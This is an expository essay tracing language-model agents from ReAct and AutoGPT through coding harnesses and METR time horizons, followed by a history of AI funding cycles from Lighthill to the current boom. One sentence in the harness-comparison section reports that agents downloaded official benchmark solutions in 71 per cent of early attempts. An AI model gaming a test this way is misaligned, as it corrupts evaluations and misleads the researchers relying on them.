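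More space would not have fixed this completely. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of ReAct's wrong answers to questions that needed several Wikipedia lookups. They attributed 47 per cent to faulty reasoning, including cases where the model kept repeating its previous thoughts and actions. AutoGPT's self-criticism was a weak safeguard against such mistakes because it came from the same model with the same information. If GPT-4 wrongly treated a file as finished, its criticism probably did too.

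### CoALA's description of an agent

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) connected these programs with older work. It proposed a framework called CoALA, which describes an agent by its memory, possible actions and decision procedure. Memory is either working or long-term. Actions are either external, such as sending a command to a robot, or internal, such as retrieving a memory or reasoning. The decision procedure is a loop of planning and execution, much like Soar's.

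The comparison with Soar rests on an analogy between rules and language models. A rule in an older system might state that if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, the program should turn on the furnace. A language model that reads a description of a cold room and an idle furnace will give a high probability to the same action, although nobody wrote the rule. In the notation of Sumers and colleagues, a model given the text X can apply any of the rules

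X → X Yᵢ, with probability P(Yᵢ | X)

where each Yᵢ is a possible continuation. A harness determines which text the model receives next, so it plays the part of the procedure that selects rules in Soar. To make a model check its work, for example, a harness can ask for an answer, then a critique of that answer, then a new answer.

Sumers and colleagues think cognitive architectures lost popularity because they needed many hand-written rules and worked only where logical statements could describe the situation. Language models remove both restrictions, but nobody can read their "rules", and the same text can lead to different actions.

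CoALA is broad enough to cover Park's villagers, AutoGPT and an agent that repairs software. That makes it useful for comparing them, but it also means an agent can fit the framework and still repeat the same steps without making progress.

### Coding agents and their harnesses

Programming suited the cycle unusually well because an agent can run its code and get error messages that don't depend on its assessment of the code. In 2024 John Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from software projects. The model solved about 1.3 per cent of the problems when it received relevant files and had to answer in a single response, and 12.5 per cent when it could search, edit and run code through their harness, SWE-agent.

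By 2026 several harnesses were established products. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares three of them. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single tool, the command line, and never shortens the conversation. Claude Code and OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and they condense the conversation when it gets long. The instructions and tool descriptions take up 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent and 16,600 in Claude Code, about twice what the standard GPT-4 of 2023 could read at once.

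The harnesses also differ in details that a diagram of the cycle wouldn't show. If a model's response reaches the maximum length, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. On a set of 445 tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended when a response reached that limit, and 33 of those attempts failed.

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested remedies for AutoGPT's problems. One version of a harness kept the whole conversation in order. The other shortened old tool results as space ran out and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stopped making progress. With a limit of 20,480 tokens of context and eight minutes per attempt, the same model solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. Programmers could therefore fix some of the agent's tendency to lose track by changing the harness, without a better model.

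Agents still often fail to detect when they are stuck. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the typical failed attempt contained 1.6 to 2 times as much model-written text as the typical success. Agents that ran a test after their last edit had about twice the odds of solving the problem, even after adjustment for the harness, the programming language and the length of the attempt. Some of this difference may arise because some problems are both easier to test and easier to solve.

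### What modern agents share with older architectures

CoALA shows that an agent's parts can have the same names as Soar's. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Haodi Fan and Zucong Lan examined the harder question of whether the parts work the same way. They compared ten older architectures with eight general agent platforms and 42 more specialised systems, using work available by 26 July 2026. For each mechanism, they recorded what information it uses, what triggers it, what it changes, what persists afterwards, what happens when it fails, how it learns and what limits its use of resources.

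They then gave each match two separate codes, one for its relation to the older mechanism and one for how fully the modern system implements it:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E1 | The modern source names the older architecture as the origin of the mechanism |
| E2 | The modern system stores and controls information in a similar structure |
| E3 | It solves the same problem with a different internal organisation |
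| E4 | The structures look alike, but there is no evidence of borrowing |
| D0 | Only the idea or label is similar |
| D1 | The program has a function with a similar role |
| D2 | The program has the relevant information and components, but nothing makes them act automatically |
| D3 | A definite event triggers the mechanism |
| D4 | Experience also changes how the mechanism behaves in future |

For example, a function that searches stored text is D1. A system that learns from its results which memories to keep is D4, even if its memory works quite differently from ACT-R's.

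For six of the ten architectures, Fan and Lan found at least one modern system that reached D4 on some mechanism. For three others, the highest level was D3. For Hearsay-II, a 1970s speech-recognition system whose specialised programs worked on shared partial guesses, it was only D2. Most modern systems had a comparable mechanism, but the older architecture was not named as its source, so the resemblance is weak evidence that old designs guided their builders.

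### An impasse in Soar and an error in an agent

When Soar can't choose or apply an operator, it identifies the type of impasse, works on it in a separate substate and can store the solution as a rule. Modern agents have versions of most of these steps, but they are spread across different programs.

Suppose a coding agent's tests fail because a database isn't running. A system like PALADIN would classify the error and look up a response, such as starting the database. Shepherd lets an agent try the repair in a copy of an earlier state without losing the original. Reflexion could then save a note for the next attempt, perhaps to start the database before running the tests. Fan and Lan rate PALADIN D3 and E3, Shepherd D3 and E2, and Reflexion D4 and E3.

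These systems preserve three useful properties of Soar's method: the type of failure affects the response, an agent can experiment without damaging its main work, and a failure can change later behaviour. But none of the systems in the review connects them as Soar does. An agent might change its files before anyone has checked the diagnosis. Reflexion's note might omit the conditions that made it correct. If another project's database runs on a different computer, following the note and starting a local one might send the agent's tests to an empty copy. Soar's rule would include the facts the solution depended on, so it would be less likely to apply in the wrong place.

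Connecting the steps might not help, since Soar's learned rules sometimes slowed it down or went out of date. Fan and Lan therefore treat the value of adding the missing connection as something to test, and list results that would count against it, including a wrong diagnosis or no reduction in repeated failures.

### Five missing combinations and one that exists

Their search for such connections produced six candidates. A system called GraSP turned out to have one of them already, which left five:

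| Missing combination | What an agent would do |
|---|---|
| Memory access and usefulness | Choose what to recall by weighing how easily it can retrieve an item, how long that takes, what it costs and how much it would improve the next action |
| Failure, separate workspace and learning | Work on a specific kind of failure without disturbing the main task, then save the solution with its conditions |
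| Competition and broadcast | Let memories, plans and warnings compete for limited space, share the winner with every component and learn which choices helped |
| Commitment and change of method | Keep a goal until a stated condition calls for reconsideration, and change its method during the task without changing the goal |
| Uncertainty and resources | Carry one estimate of uncertainty through the whole task and use it to decide when to check, spend more, interrupt or stop |

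GraSP manages reusable skills. It estimates how well they suit a task, partly from their past success. If its confidence is low, it uses a ReAct loop. Otherwise it arranges the skills in a graph, with conditions that must hold before and after each one, and checks those conditions as it runs. When a step fails, it tries a limited set of repairs, and if those don't work, it makes a new plan or switches to ReAct.

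The other five are more specific than most of the missing parts in older designs. The pieces of each already exist, and Fan and Lan name where in current software the combination could go and an existing system it would have to beat. The remaining work is largely to build the combinations and test whether they are worth having, since no one has shown that agents need any of the five.

The scores are provisional because a single coder assigned them, and no second person has scored the systems independently to check agreement. Two inconsistencies suggest that this matters. The table that defines the codes gives the match between the resource manager AIOS and the older architecture EPIC as its example of E4, but the results list the same match as E3. The table's example of E2, a hybrid of a language model with an older design based on beliefs, desires and intentions, appears in the results as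 E1. The scores also record only the best system found for each mechanism, so a D4 may describe one research prototype and hardly any of the agents people use.

### Changing the harness or the model

An experiment can separate the effects of the harness and the model by changing one at a time. Liu and Han ran seven models in their three harnesses. They also repeated many runs unchanged, because an agent can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. They blocked internet access after finding that agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the official solution in 71 per cent of early attempts.

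In the median comparison on the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks, as did changing the harness. Changing the model changed the outcome of 26 per cent. No harness was best for every model. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 percentage points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set of tasks, but it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest ones.

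Two other comparisons point the same way. Liu and Han quote the first from *Agents' Last Exam*, a test by Yiyou Sun and colleagues:

| Comparison | Changing the harness | Changing the model |
|---|---|---|
| *Agents' Last Exam*: range of scores | 4.9 points across five harnesses | 16.8 points across twelve models |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2*: share of the variation in outcomes | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Liu and Han: tasks with a changed outcome | 13%, the same as a rerun | 26% |

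The range of scores across the twelve models was 3.4 times as wide as the range across the five harnesses. Having more models than harnesses explains only part of this difference. If both mattered equally and scores were normally distributed, the range across models would be only about 1.4 times as wide. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the particular task explained 32 per cent of the variation, far more than the model or the harness.

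The choice of harness affects cost more than success rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that harnesses differed by up to 8 percentage points in the share of tasks solved, but 40-fold in tokens used per solved task. Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with one model, but less than 10 per cent more with others.

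These results seem to conflict with Lewis's, where a change of harness raised the number of solved tasks by two thirds. Changing the harness probably matters a lot when the original lacks something essential, and much less once it works properly. Lewis gave the model very little space, so managing that space was essential. In a study that Liu and Han cite, one harness scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4 per cent with a complete one.

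The same explanation fits the history. GPT-4 Turbo's score on SWE-bench rose more than ninefold when it worked in a cycle of actions instead of giving a single answer. Later changes to the harness seem to have added less. When Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a version of Claude Code from a year earlier, the number of hard tasks it solved changed by at most one. With Claude Opus 5.5, the very simple mini-SWE-agent solved 37 of the 45 hard tasks, and Claude Code solved 36 or 37.

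Most of the recent progress therefore came from the models, but their exact share can't be calculated. Developers now train models to use tools over many steps, so a model may have learned behavior that an earlier harness had to enforce. Training can also make a model depend on a particular harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points when run in another.

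### What METR's time horizons measure

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how far agents have come. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it has an even chance of success. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula METR originally used:

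log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and METR estimates α and β for each model. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). If α is 4 and β is 0.5, the horizon is 2⁸, or 256 minutes. The same model would have an 80 per cent chance only on tasks of about 37 minutes, so a horizon of four hours doesn't mean the model can reliably do four hours of work. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the agent takes.

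GPT-4, the model behind the first AutoGPT, has an estimated time horizon of four minutes. Time horizons doubled about every four months on METR's original plot, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks for METR's November update. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), they found that capabilities were still improving rapidly but getting harder to measure.

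The exact figures are much less certain than the trend. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more in the set it introduced in January, and used estimates for the rest. Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the organisation estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of that analysis.

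Equal proportional increases in task length may not be equally hard for AI, either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The largest uncertainty is about work that a program can't score. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. Code can pass its tests and still be hard for anyone else to maintain. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of these tests useful, though the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

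Tests on real office work had similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80 per cent success with figures from inside two companies. The horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam used extrapolations from another index, not METR's own measurements, so the exact ratios are weak evidence about METR's tasks. But the companies' figures suggest that agents find messy work much harder than tasks with a clear test.

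### Whether agents have stalled

Language-model agents as a whole are a counterexample to the pattern of early agreement followed by a stall, at least where a program can check the result, though the first agents fit it. By the end of 2023, researchers had a shared cycle and a framework to describe it, but AutoGPT and BabyAGI worked mainly on short jobs and other agents soon overtook them. Agents kept using the cycle, and by METR's estimates the software tasks they could complete grew from about four minutes with GPT-4 to about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, roughly three years later.

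Language-model agents recovered because the cycle left most of the difficult decisions to the model, a single component that developers knew how to improve. CogPrime's designers had to make many different components work together, whereas an agent's builders could replace the model and keep nearly everything else. Agreement on the cycle was little help in predicting when this approach would work. AutoGPT had the right cycle in 2023, but its model couldn't yet choose well enough at each step.

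It is too early to say whether agents have succeeded or stalled at work that depends on judgement. They are improving, but from a lower level, and researchers have fewer ways to measure the improvement or train for it. The five missing combinations might help, since knowing when to reconsider a plan or stop matters most when no test reveals a failure. A fair trial would add one combination to an agent, keep the model, tools and budget the same, and include enough reruns to tell a real gain from luck.

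## How promises, funding and disappointment followed one another

Researchers often need money to find out whether a design works, so they have to tell funders what it will achieve before anyone knows. Histories of AI usually describe the result as a loop in which a demonstration on a small problem leads to a broad promise, the promise brings money and deadlines, and missed goals bring cuts or a narrower aim. The low point, when funding and confidence both fall, is called an AI winter.

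Machine translation went from promise to funding to disappointment in twelve years. In 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated about 60 Russian sentences into English, using 250 words and six rules. The Georgetown linguist Léon Dostert thought useful translation might be three to five years away, and US agencies spent about 20 million dollars on machine translation research over the next decade. In 1966, a committee known as ALPAC reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none would soon. The government then cancelled its funding for translation projects, according to a textbook quoted in Muehlhauser's 2016 study of AI forecasts.

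Other famous episodes fit the loop less well, and some of the best-known promises are doubtful.

### Forecasts from 1956 to 1973

Muehlhauser places the peak of optimism about human-level machines between 1956 and 1973. Some predictions from those years were as bold as the period's reputation suggests. In 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that by 1978 machines would be designing better machines, in an "explosive development" of science. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to 1994, give or take ten years.

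In 1970, *Life* magazine published the most embarrassing forecast, quoting Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The quotation may not be genuine. Minsky denied having said it and later called it "made up". The article also had other serious errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and claiming that a robot named Shakey could explore the moon for months, when it had trouble travelling down a straight corridor. But Minsky was an optimist, and in 1967 he had written that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

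In his best-known forecast, Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Muehlhauser doubts that he meant general intelligence, because the same passage leaves people with an advantage in rough physical work, some problem-solving and face-to-face services. But Simon was writing about comparative advantage, which depends on relative costs. A person can keep a job that a machine is able to do if the machine is worth more elsewhere. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh quotes another statement from 1960, in which Simon expected machines to be technically able to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years. The usual reading, that Simon was predicting general machine intelligence, therefore seems about right.

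But he and Minsky were not typical of their field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27 per cent expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 years. Nearly six in ten therefore expected it by 2022, so the group was more divided than sceptical. John Pierce of Bell Labs, an outsider, also resisted the optimists. When Minsky offered bets in 1961 on what computers would eventually do, Pierce replied, "how long do we have to wait?"

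Early funding also came with fewer deadlines than the cycle of promises, funding and disappointment suggests. ARPA, as DARPA was then called, reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. According to Haigh, most of this money went to MIT and Stanford without competitive review or a commitment to specific results. The laboratories could therefore miss all the dates Simon had predicted without breaking an agreement.

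### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research and asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, for an independent view. He spent about two months on his survey, which the council published in 1973 with four responses. The collection is now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

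Lighthill sorted the research into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, covered machines for particular purposes, such as reading print. Category C covered computer models of the brain and of human psychology. Category B, "building robots", came between them and included programs that imitated human abilities on a chessboard or a table of toy blocks. Its supporters justified it mainly as a bridge between the other two that would supply both with ideas.

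He thought A and C had made respectable but disappointing progress, and that B had failed as a bridge between them. As a mathematician, he singled out one cause, the combinatorial explosion. Programs succeeded when programmers supplied detailed human knowledge of the subject, as in a system that worked out chemical structures from laboratory measurements. General methods did badly, and they also had to compete with ordinary engineering, which had already produced an automatic aircraft landing system that had to satisfy the regulator that its failure rate was below one in ten million.

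Lighthill expected AI to split up over the next 25 years as each part moved closer to its applications. He also reported that most people who had studied the work thought it unrealistic to expect general systems that could learn and handle a large store of knowledge before the end of the century, and they were right. He judged that reading handwriting was "completely out of reach", but 17 years later Yann LeCun's network was reading handwritten postcodes.

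The psychologist Stuart Sutherland objected to the categories. He wanted B to stand for basic research, with its own aim of finding the mechanisms that can produce intelligent behaviour. On that view, a program that stacks blocks may teach researchers something even if it is useless in a factory and unlike a brain. This was a good reply to the charge that B had no purpose, but it didn't show that the mechanisms would work outside the blocks world. Sutherland also thought much British work was seven years behind the leading American laboratories, and he advised against immediately spending a large sum, such as a million pounds.

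Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, mostly agreed with Lighthill. He called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label" for a mix of activities too indefinite for anyone to have a coherent policy about. He thought condemning the whole field would penalise good projects, while giving it special access to money would waste resources. John McCarthy complained in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that Lighthill had named many authors but no specific papers.

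Disappointment with AI was only one reason for the report. Haigh writes that the council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, uses Lighthill's papers to make the more cautious claim that the council gave this apparently independent review some direction at the start. Agar also found that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Choosing Lighthill therefore made a harsh verdict on category B more likely.

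According to one account that Muehlhauser quotes, government support for AI then ended at all but two British universities. It returned in the 1980s through the Alvey programme, a national computing effort worth about 350 million pounds. In a 1982 letter that Agar cites, Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI in Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines".

### Whether the 1970s were a winter

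Many accounts connect Lighthill's report with a wider collapse from 1974 to 1980, but American funding changed partly for another reason. During the Vietnam War, critics worried that the military had too much influence over universities, and in 1973 Congress barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose. A laboratory could then lose its funding even if it had met all its technical goals.

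Haigh looked for signs that the field as a whole had shrunk and instead found signs of growth. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, or about 23 per cent a year, slightly faster than in the four years before the report. The term "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

A membership fee is far smaller than a research grant, so these figures measure interest better than funding. But the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser quotes, recalled that the promise of applications had kept overall funding up and called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Confidence in general intelligence, however, declined. The computer designer Danny Hillis found MIT's laboratory growing explosively in 1974. When he joined it a few years later, methods that had worked in simple demonstrations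 were failing on larger problems. As the field grew, researchers increasingly turned to the narrower aim of building programs with expert knowledge of one subject.

Memoirs from the laboratories that lost the most money can make this look like a collapse. In *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, Garvey (2018) makes the related criticism that AI insiders wrote most of the field's history, usually from a narrowly American perspective. The next large promise came from Japan.

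### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at 54.15 billion yen, or about 417 million dollars, over the following decade. The project employed around 100 young engineers, and several hundred more people worked for its subcontractors.

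The project's main idea was that future computers should be built around logical inference from stored knowledge. ICOT, the institute that ran the project, set out this idea in *Aim of the Project*. Its engineers chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer searches for conclusions. One rule might be that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z. To find Ann's grandchildren, the computer looks up her children and then theirs. If she has four children, four processors can each look up one child's children at the same time. ICOT also designed parallel computers to run such searches simultaneously.

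The engineers built these machines and an operating system for them. *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, the project's own account, calls the combination the fastest machine for processing symbols. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) praised the use of logic as a single framework for hardware and software and reported enormous gains from parallel processing. Bibel specialized in automated deduction, so he was a well-informed but sympathetic judge.

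But faster inference didn't supply the missing knowledge or overcome the combinatorial explosion. Ordinary computers were also improving quickly, which made it hard for specialised machines to stay ahead. A smaller follow-on project later adapted the software to run on standard computers.

People later remembered the Fifth Generation project as a failure, but whether it failed depends on which of its aims they consider. It built working parallel inference machines and had never planned to sell a product, but it didn't produce the computers with broad understanding that many foreign observers had expected. McCarthy (1983) had already noticed that the project's slogan, "knowledge information processing", promised important advances towards AI but was "non-committal about specific performance".

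### The expert-systems boom

The project's largest effect may have been on other countries' budgets. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a pioneer of expert systems, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the government invested heavily. Haigh describes the success of this campaign in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, another column for *Communications of the ACM*. American companies formed a research consortium, Britain started Alvey, and European countries set up a joint programme called ESPRIT. In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about a billion dollars over ten years. DARPA promised Congress military applications, including self-driving vehicles.

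Most of the excitement was about narrow products. Muehlhauser cites a collection of forecasts with only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolated from growing computer power rather than from expert systems. In 1984, *Fortune* called expert systems the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering, but also reported that they would improve on human experts in very few jobs. Because most of the companies weren't trying to build a general intelligence, the boom's collapse is weak evidence about whether researchers knew how to build one.

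A textbook that Muehlhauser quotes says the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. But *AI memories*, a blog post by someone who worked with the vendors, says the expert-systems business never became very large. Both can be true, because the textbook's figure includes robots, vision systems and specialised hardware.

The market collapsed even though some of the products worked. XCON saved enough money to cover its upkeep, but by 1989 Digital Equipment Corporation had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Companies that had bought such software to replace experts had to hire AI specialists to maintain it. These specialists were scarce and expensive, and few customers could afford a maintenance staff as large as Digital's.

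Haigh compares this with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. They also began as a disputed research idea, and start-ups with university ties sold them at about the same time. But many kinds of business could use the same database software, and companies such as Oracle became enormous. Early enthusiasm for the two technologies looked similar, so an investor couldn't have used it to tell which one would last.

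At a 1984 panel, Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the Japanese project went nowhere, DARPA's vehicles failed, start-ups closed and researchers renamed their work to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". He said some people were calling this an "AI Winter", after nuclear winter. Much of this happened, with DARPA abandoning its main vehicle project at the end of 1987. By 2010, books mentioned AI less than a third as often as they had at the peak.

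The AI winter was partly a decline in the use of the term "artificial intelligence." Neural-network researchers carried on under labels such as machine learning and pattern recognition. DARPA's speech recognition research had gone well, and work it had funded at Carnegie Mellon contributed to later self-driving cars. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

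### What promises do for a field

Sociologists of expectations study the effects of forecasts, whether or not they come true. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described how researchers first claim that a technology could do something valuable. If funders accept the claim, the researchers get money and time to work without making a profit, but what they promised becomes a requirement. A rival who hears about the programme may start another, as Western governments did in response to Japan's. Fisher and Severini (2025) make a similar point in *Making AI Inevitable*, where they argue that people who believe today's AI will transform society have a reason to try to develop it first.

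People at a middle distance from a technology may trust it the most. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie called this the "certainty trough" in a 1990 book on missile guidance. Engineers know how often tests go wrong, and committed opponents doubt the whole project, but managers and buyers see mainly the finished results. AI in 1984 partly fits this pattern, because experienced researchers worried about exaggeration while companies rushed to set up AI departments. Simon and Minsky don't fit it at all, since they were confident despite being as close to the work as anyone.

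A vague design attracts allies more easily because they don't have to agree on how it will work. Suppose a design raises four questions, each with two possible answers, and 160 potential supporters are spread evenly over the 16 combinations. If the proposal leaves the questions open, all 160 can read their own preferences into it. Once the designers answer all four, the proposal exactly matches the views of only ten. Many of the others may compromise, but the designers now have to persuade them.

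Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer found that this flexibility can be useful. In the natural history museum they studied, scientists, amateur collectors and administrators worked together using the same specimens and maps for different purposes. Star and Griesemer called these shared items "boundary objects". The phrase "knowledge information processing" could work in the same way. A hardware engineer could take it to mean parallel chips, a logician a programming language, and a minister the future of Japanese industry.

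Supporters of a vague programme may discover that they expected different things only when its results are judged at the end. According to Haigh's summary of Agar's research, AI's blurred categories let researchers base vast promises on narrow achievements, but also left them open to critics like Lighthill, who questioned the connection between the two. DARPA's 2005 programme on brain-inspired architectures had the same weakness.

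These theories explain how a promise attracts money, but not whether the promise is true. Supporters of a sound idea also have to raise funds, recruit allies and describe results they don't yet have, so telling good designs from bad ones requires evidence about the designs themselves.

### Whether the pattern applies to the 2020s

The current boom began in a similar way. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and investors soon supported much broader aims. In the 2025 column *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, Haigh reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI had predicted artificial general intelligence within four or five years, and Elon Musk within one or two. The period Musk gave is almost over, but the term has no agreed definition, so people can still argue about whether he was wrong.

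Haigh also compares 20th-century AI with today's. He finds that both were heavily hyped and needed the fastest computers available, but that the older kind was mostly academic, depended on government money and rarely left the laboratory. The differences from the expert-systems boom are large:

| | Expert systems in the 1980s | Language models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Expertise in narrow fields | General intelligence, and products for many fields |
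| Source of knowledge | Rules written after interviews with experts | Training on text and practice tasks |
| Use | Separate systems for separate jobs | More than a billion people using AI |
| Sales | Up to billions of dollars a year for the whole AI industry | Tens of billions a year for two companies |
| Capability | Expert-level work on some narrow tasks | Success about half the time on software tasks that take people around 12 hours |

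The sales figure combines statements from two companies. OpenAI reported that its annualized revenue had passed 20 billion dollars by the end of 2025, and Anthropic reported annualized revenue of 14 billion dollars in February 2026.

Optimists can argue that these differences remove the causes of the earlier bust. Each expert system needed its own interviews and rules, so the hundredth took nearly as much work as the first. A language-model company can sell one model to lawyers, programmers and schools, and improving it can help all of them. The evidence now comes from people using the products for ordinary work every day, rather than from a few prepared demonstrations.

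Sceptics can accept all of this and still expect a bust, because XCON was useful and its industry collapsed anyway. Investors need income to cover costs. In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned capital spending of about 500 billion dollars for the year, much of it on data centres and chips. If that equipment lasts five years, the companies have to recover about 100 billion a year from it before they pay for electricity or staff, and they plan to buy more each year. Some of it also supports advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services, so it would be unfair to compare the whole sum with OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. But the companies are clearly counting on rapid growth. Sceptics can add that models still do less well on work that no program can score, such as Epoch AI's office tasks.

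The number of past cycles adds little to either case. If someone starts with no idea how often booms end in busts, and b of the n booms so far have done so, a simple estimate for the next one is

(b + 1) / (n + 2)

In the traditional history, two AI booms were each followed by a winter, which gives an estimate of 75 per cent. If Haigh is right that only the second winter was real, and the first boom led to steady growth, the estimate falls to 50 per cent. Adding relational databases as another boom that lasted lowers it to 40 per cent. These numbers depend almost entirely on what counts as a similar case, and the two sides disagree about that. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society are largely about how to read the history of technology. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, accepts that individual technologies level off, but expects a new one to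 take over each time, so that overall progress keeps accelerating.

Missed deadlines are also weak evidence about what will eventually be possible. In *AI: great expectations* (Brooks, 1988), Rodney Brooks mocked a Stanford professor who had supposedly predicted in 1962 that people would soon program computers by talking to neural networks in English. When Brooks republished the column in 2025, he checked the professor's paper and admitted that he had overstated its claim. He still thought the optimism of 1962 was unjustified, because the planned machine had about 1,500 weights. But he acknowledged that writing programs on request had become one of the more reliable uses of language models.

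A financial bust and a technical stall would also look different. If investors lost confidence, spending would fall but existing models would keep working, much as people kept using the internet after the crash of 2000. Research could still suffer. Senator points out in *Implications for AI Research* that past busts reduced research funding as well as commercial investment. In a technical stall, companies would keep spending but their new models would stop improving on difficult work. By late 2026 there was no sign of such a stall on software tasks with clear tests.
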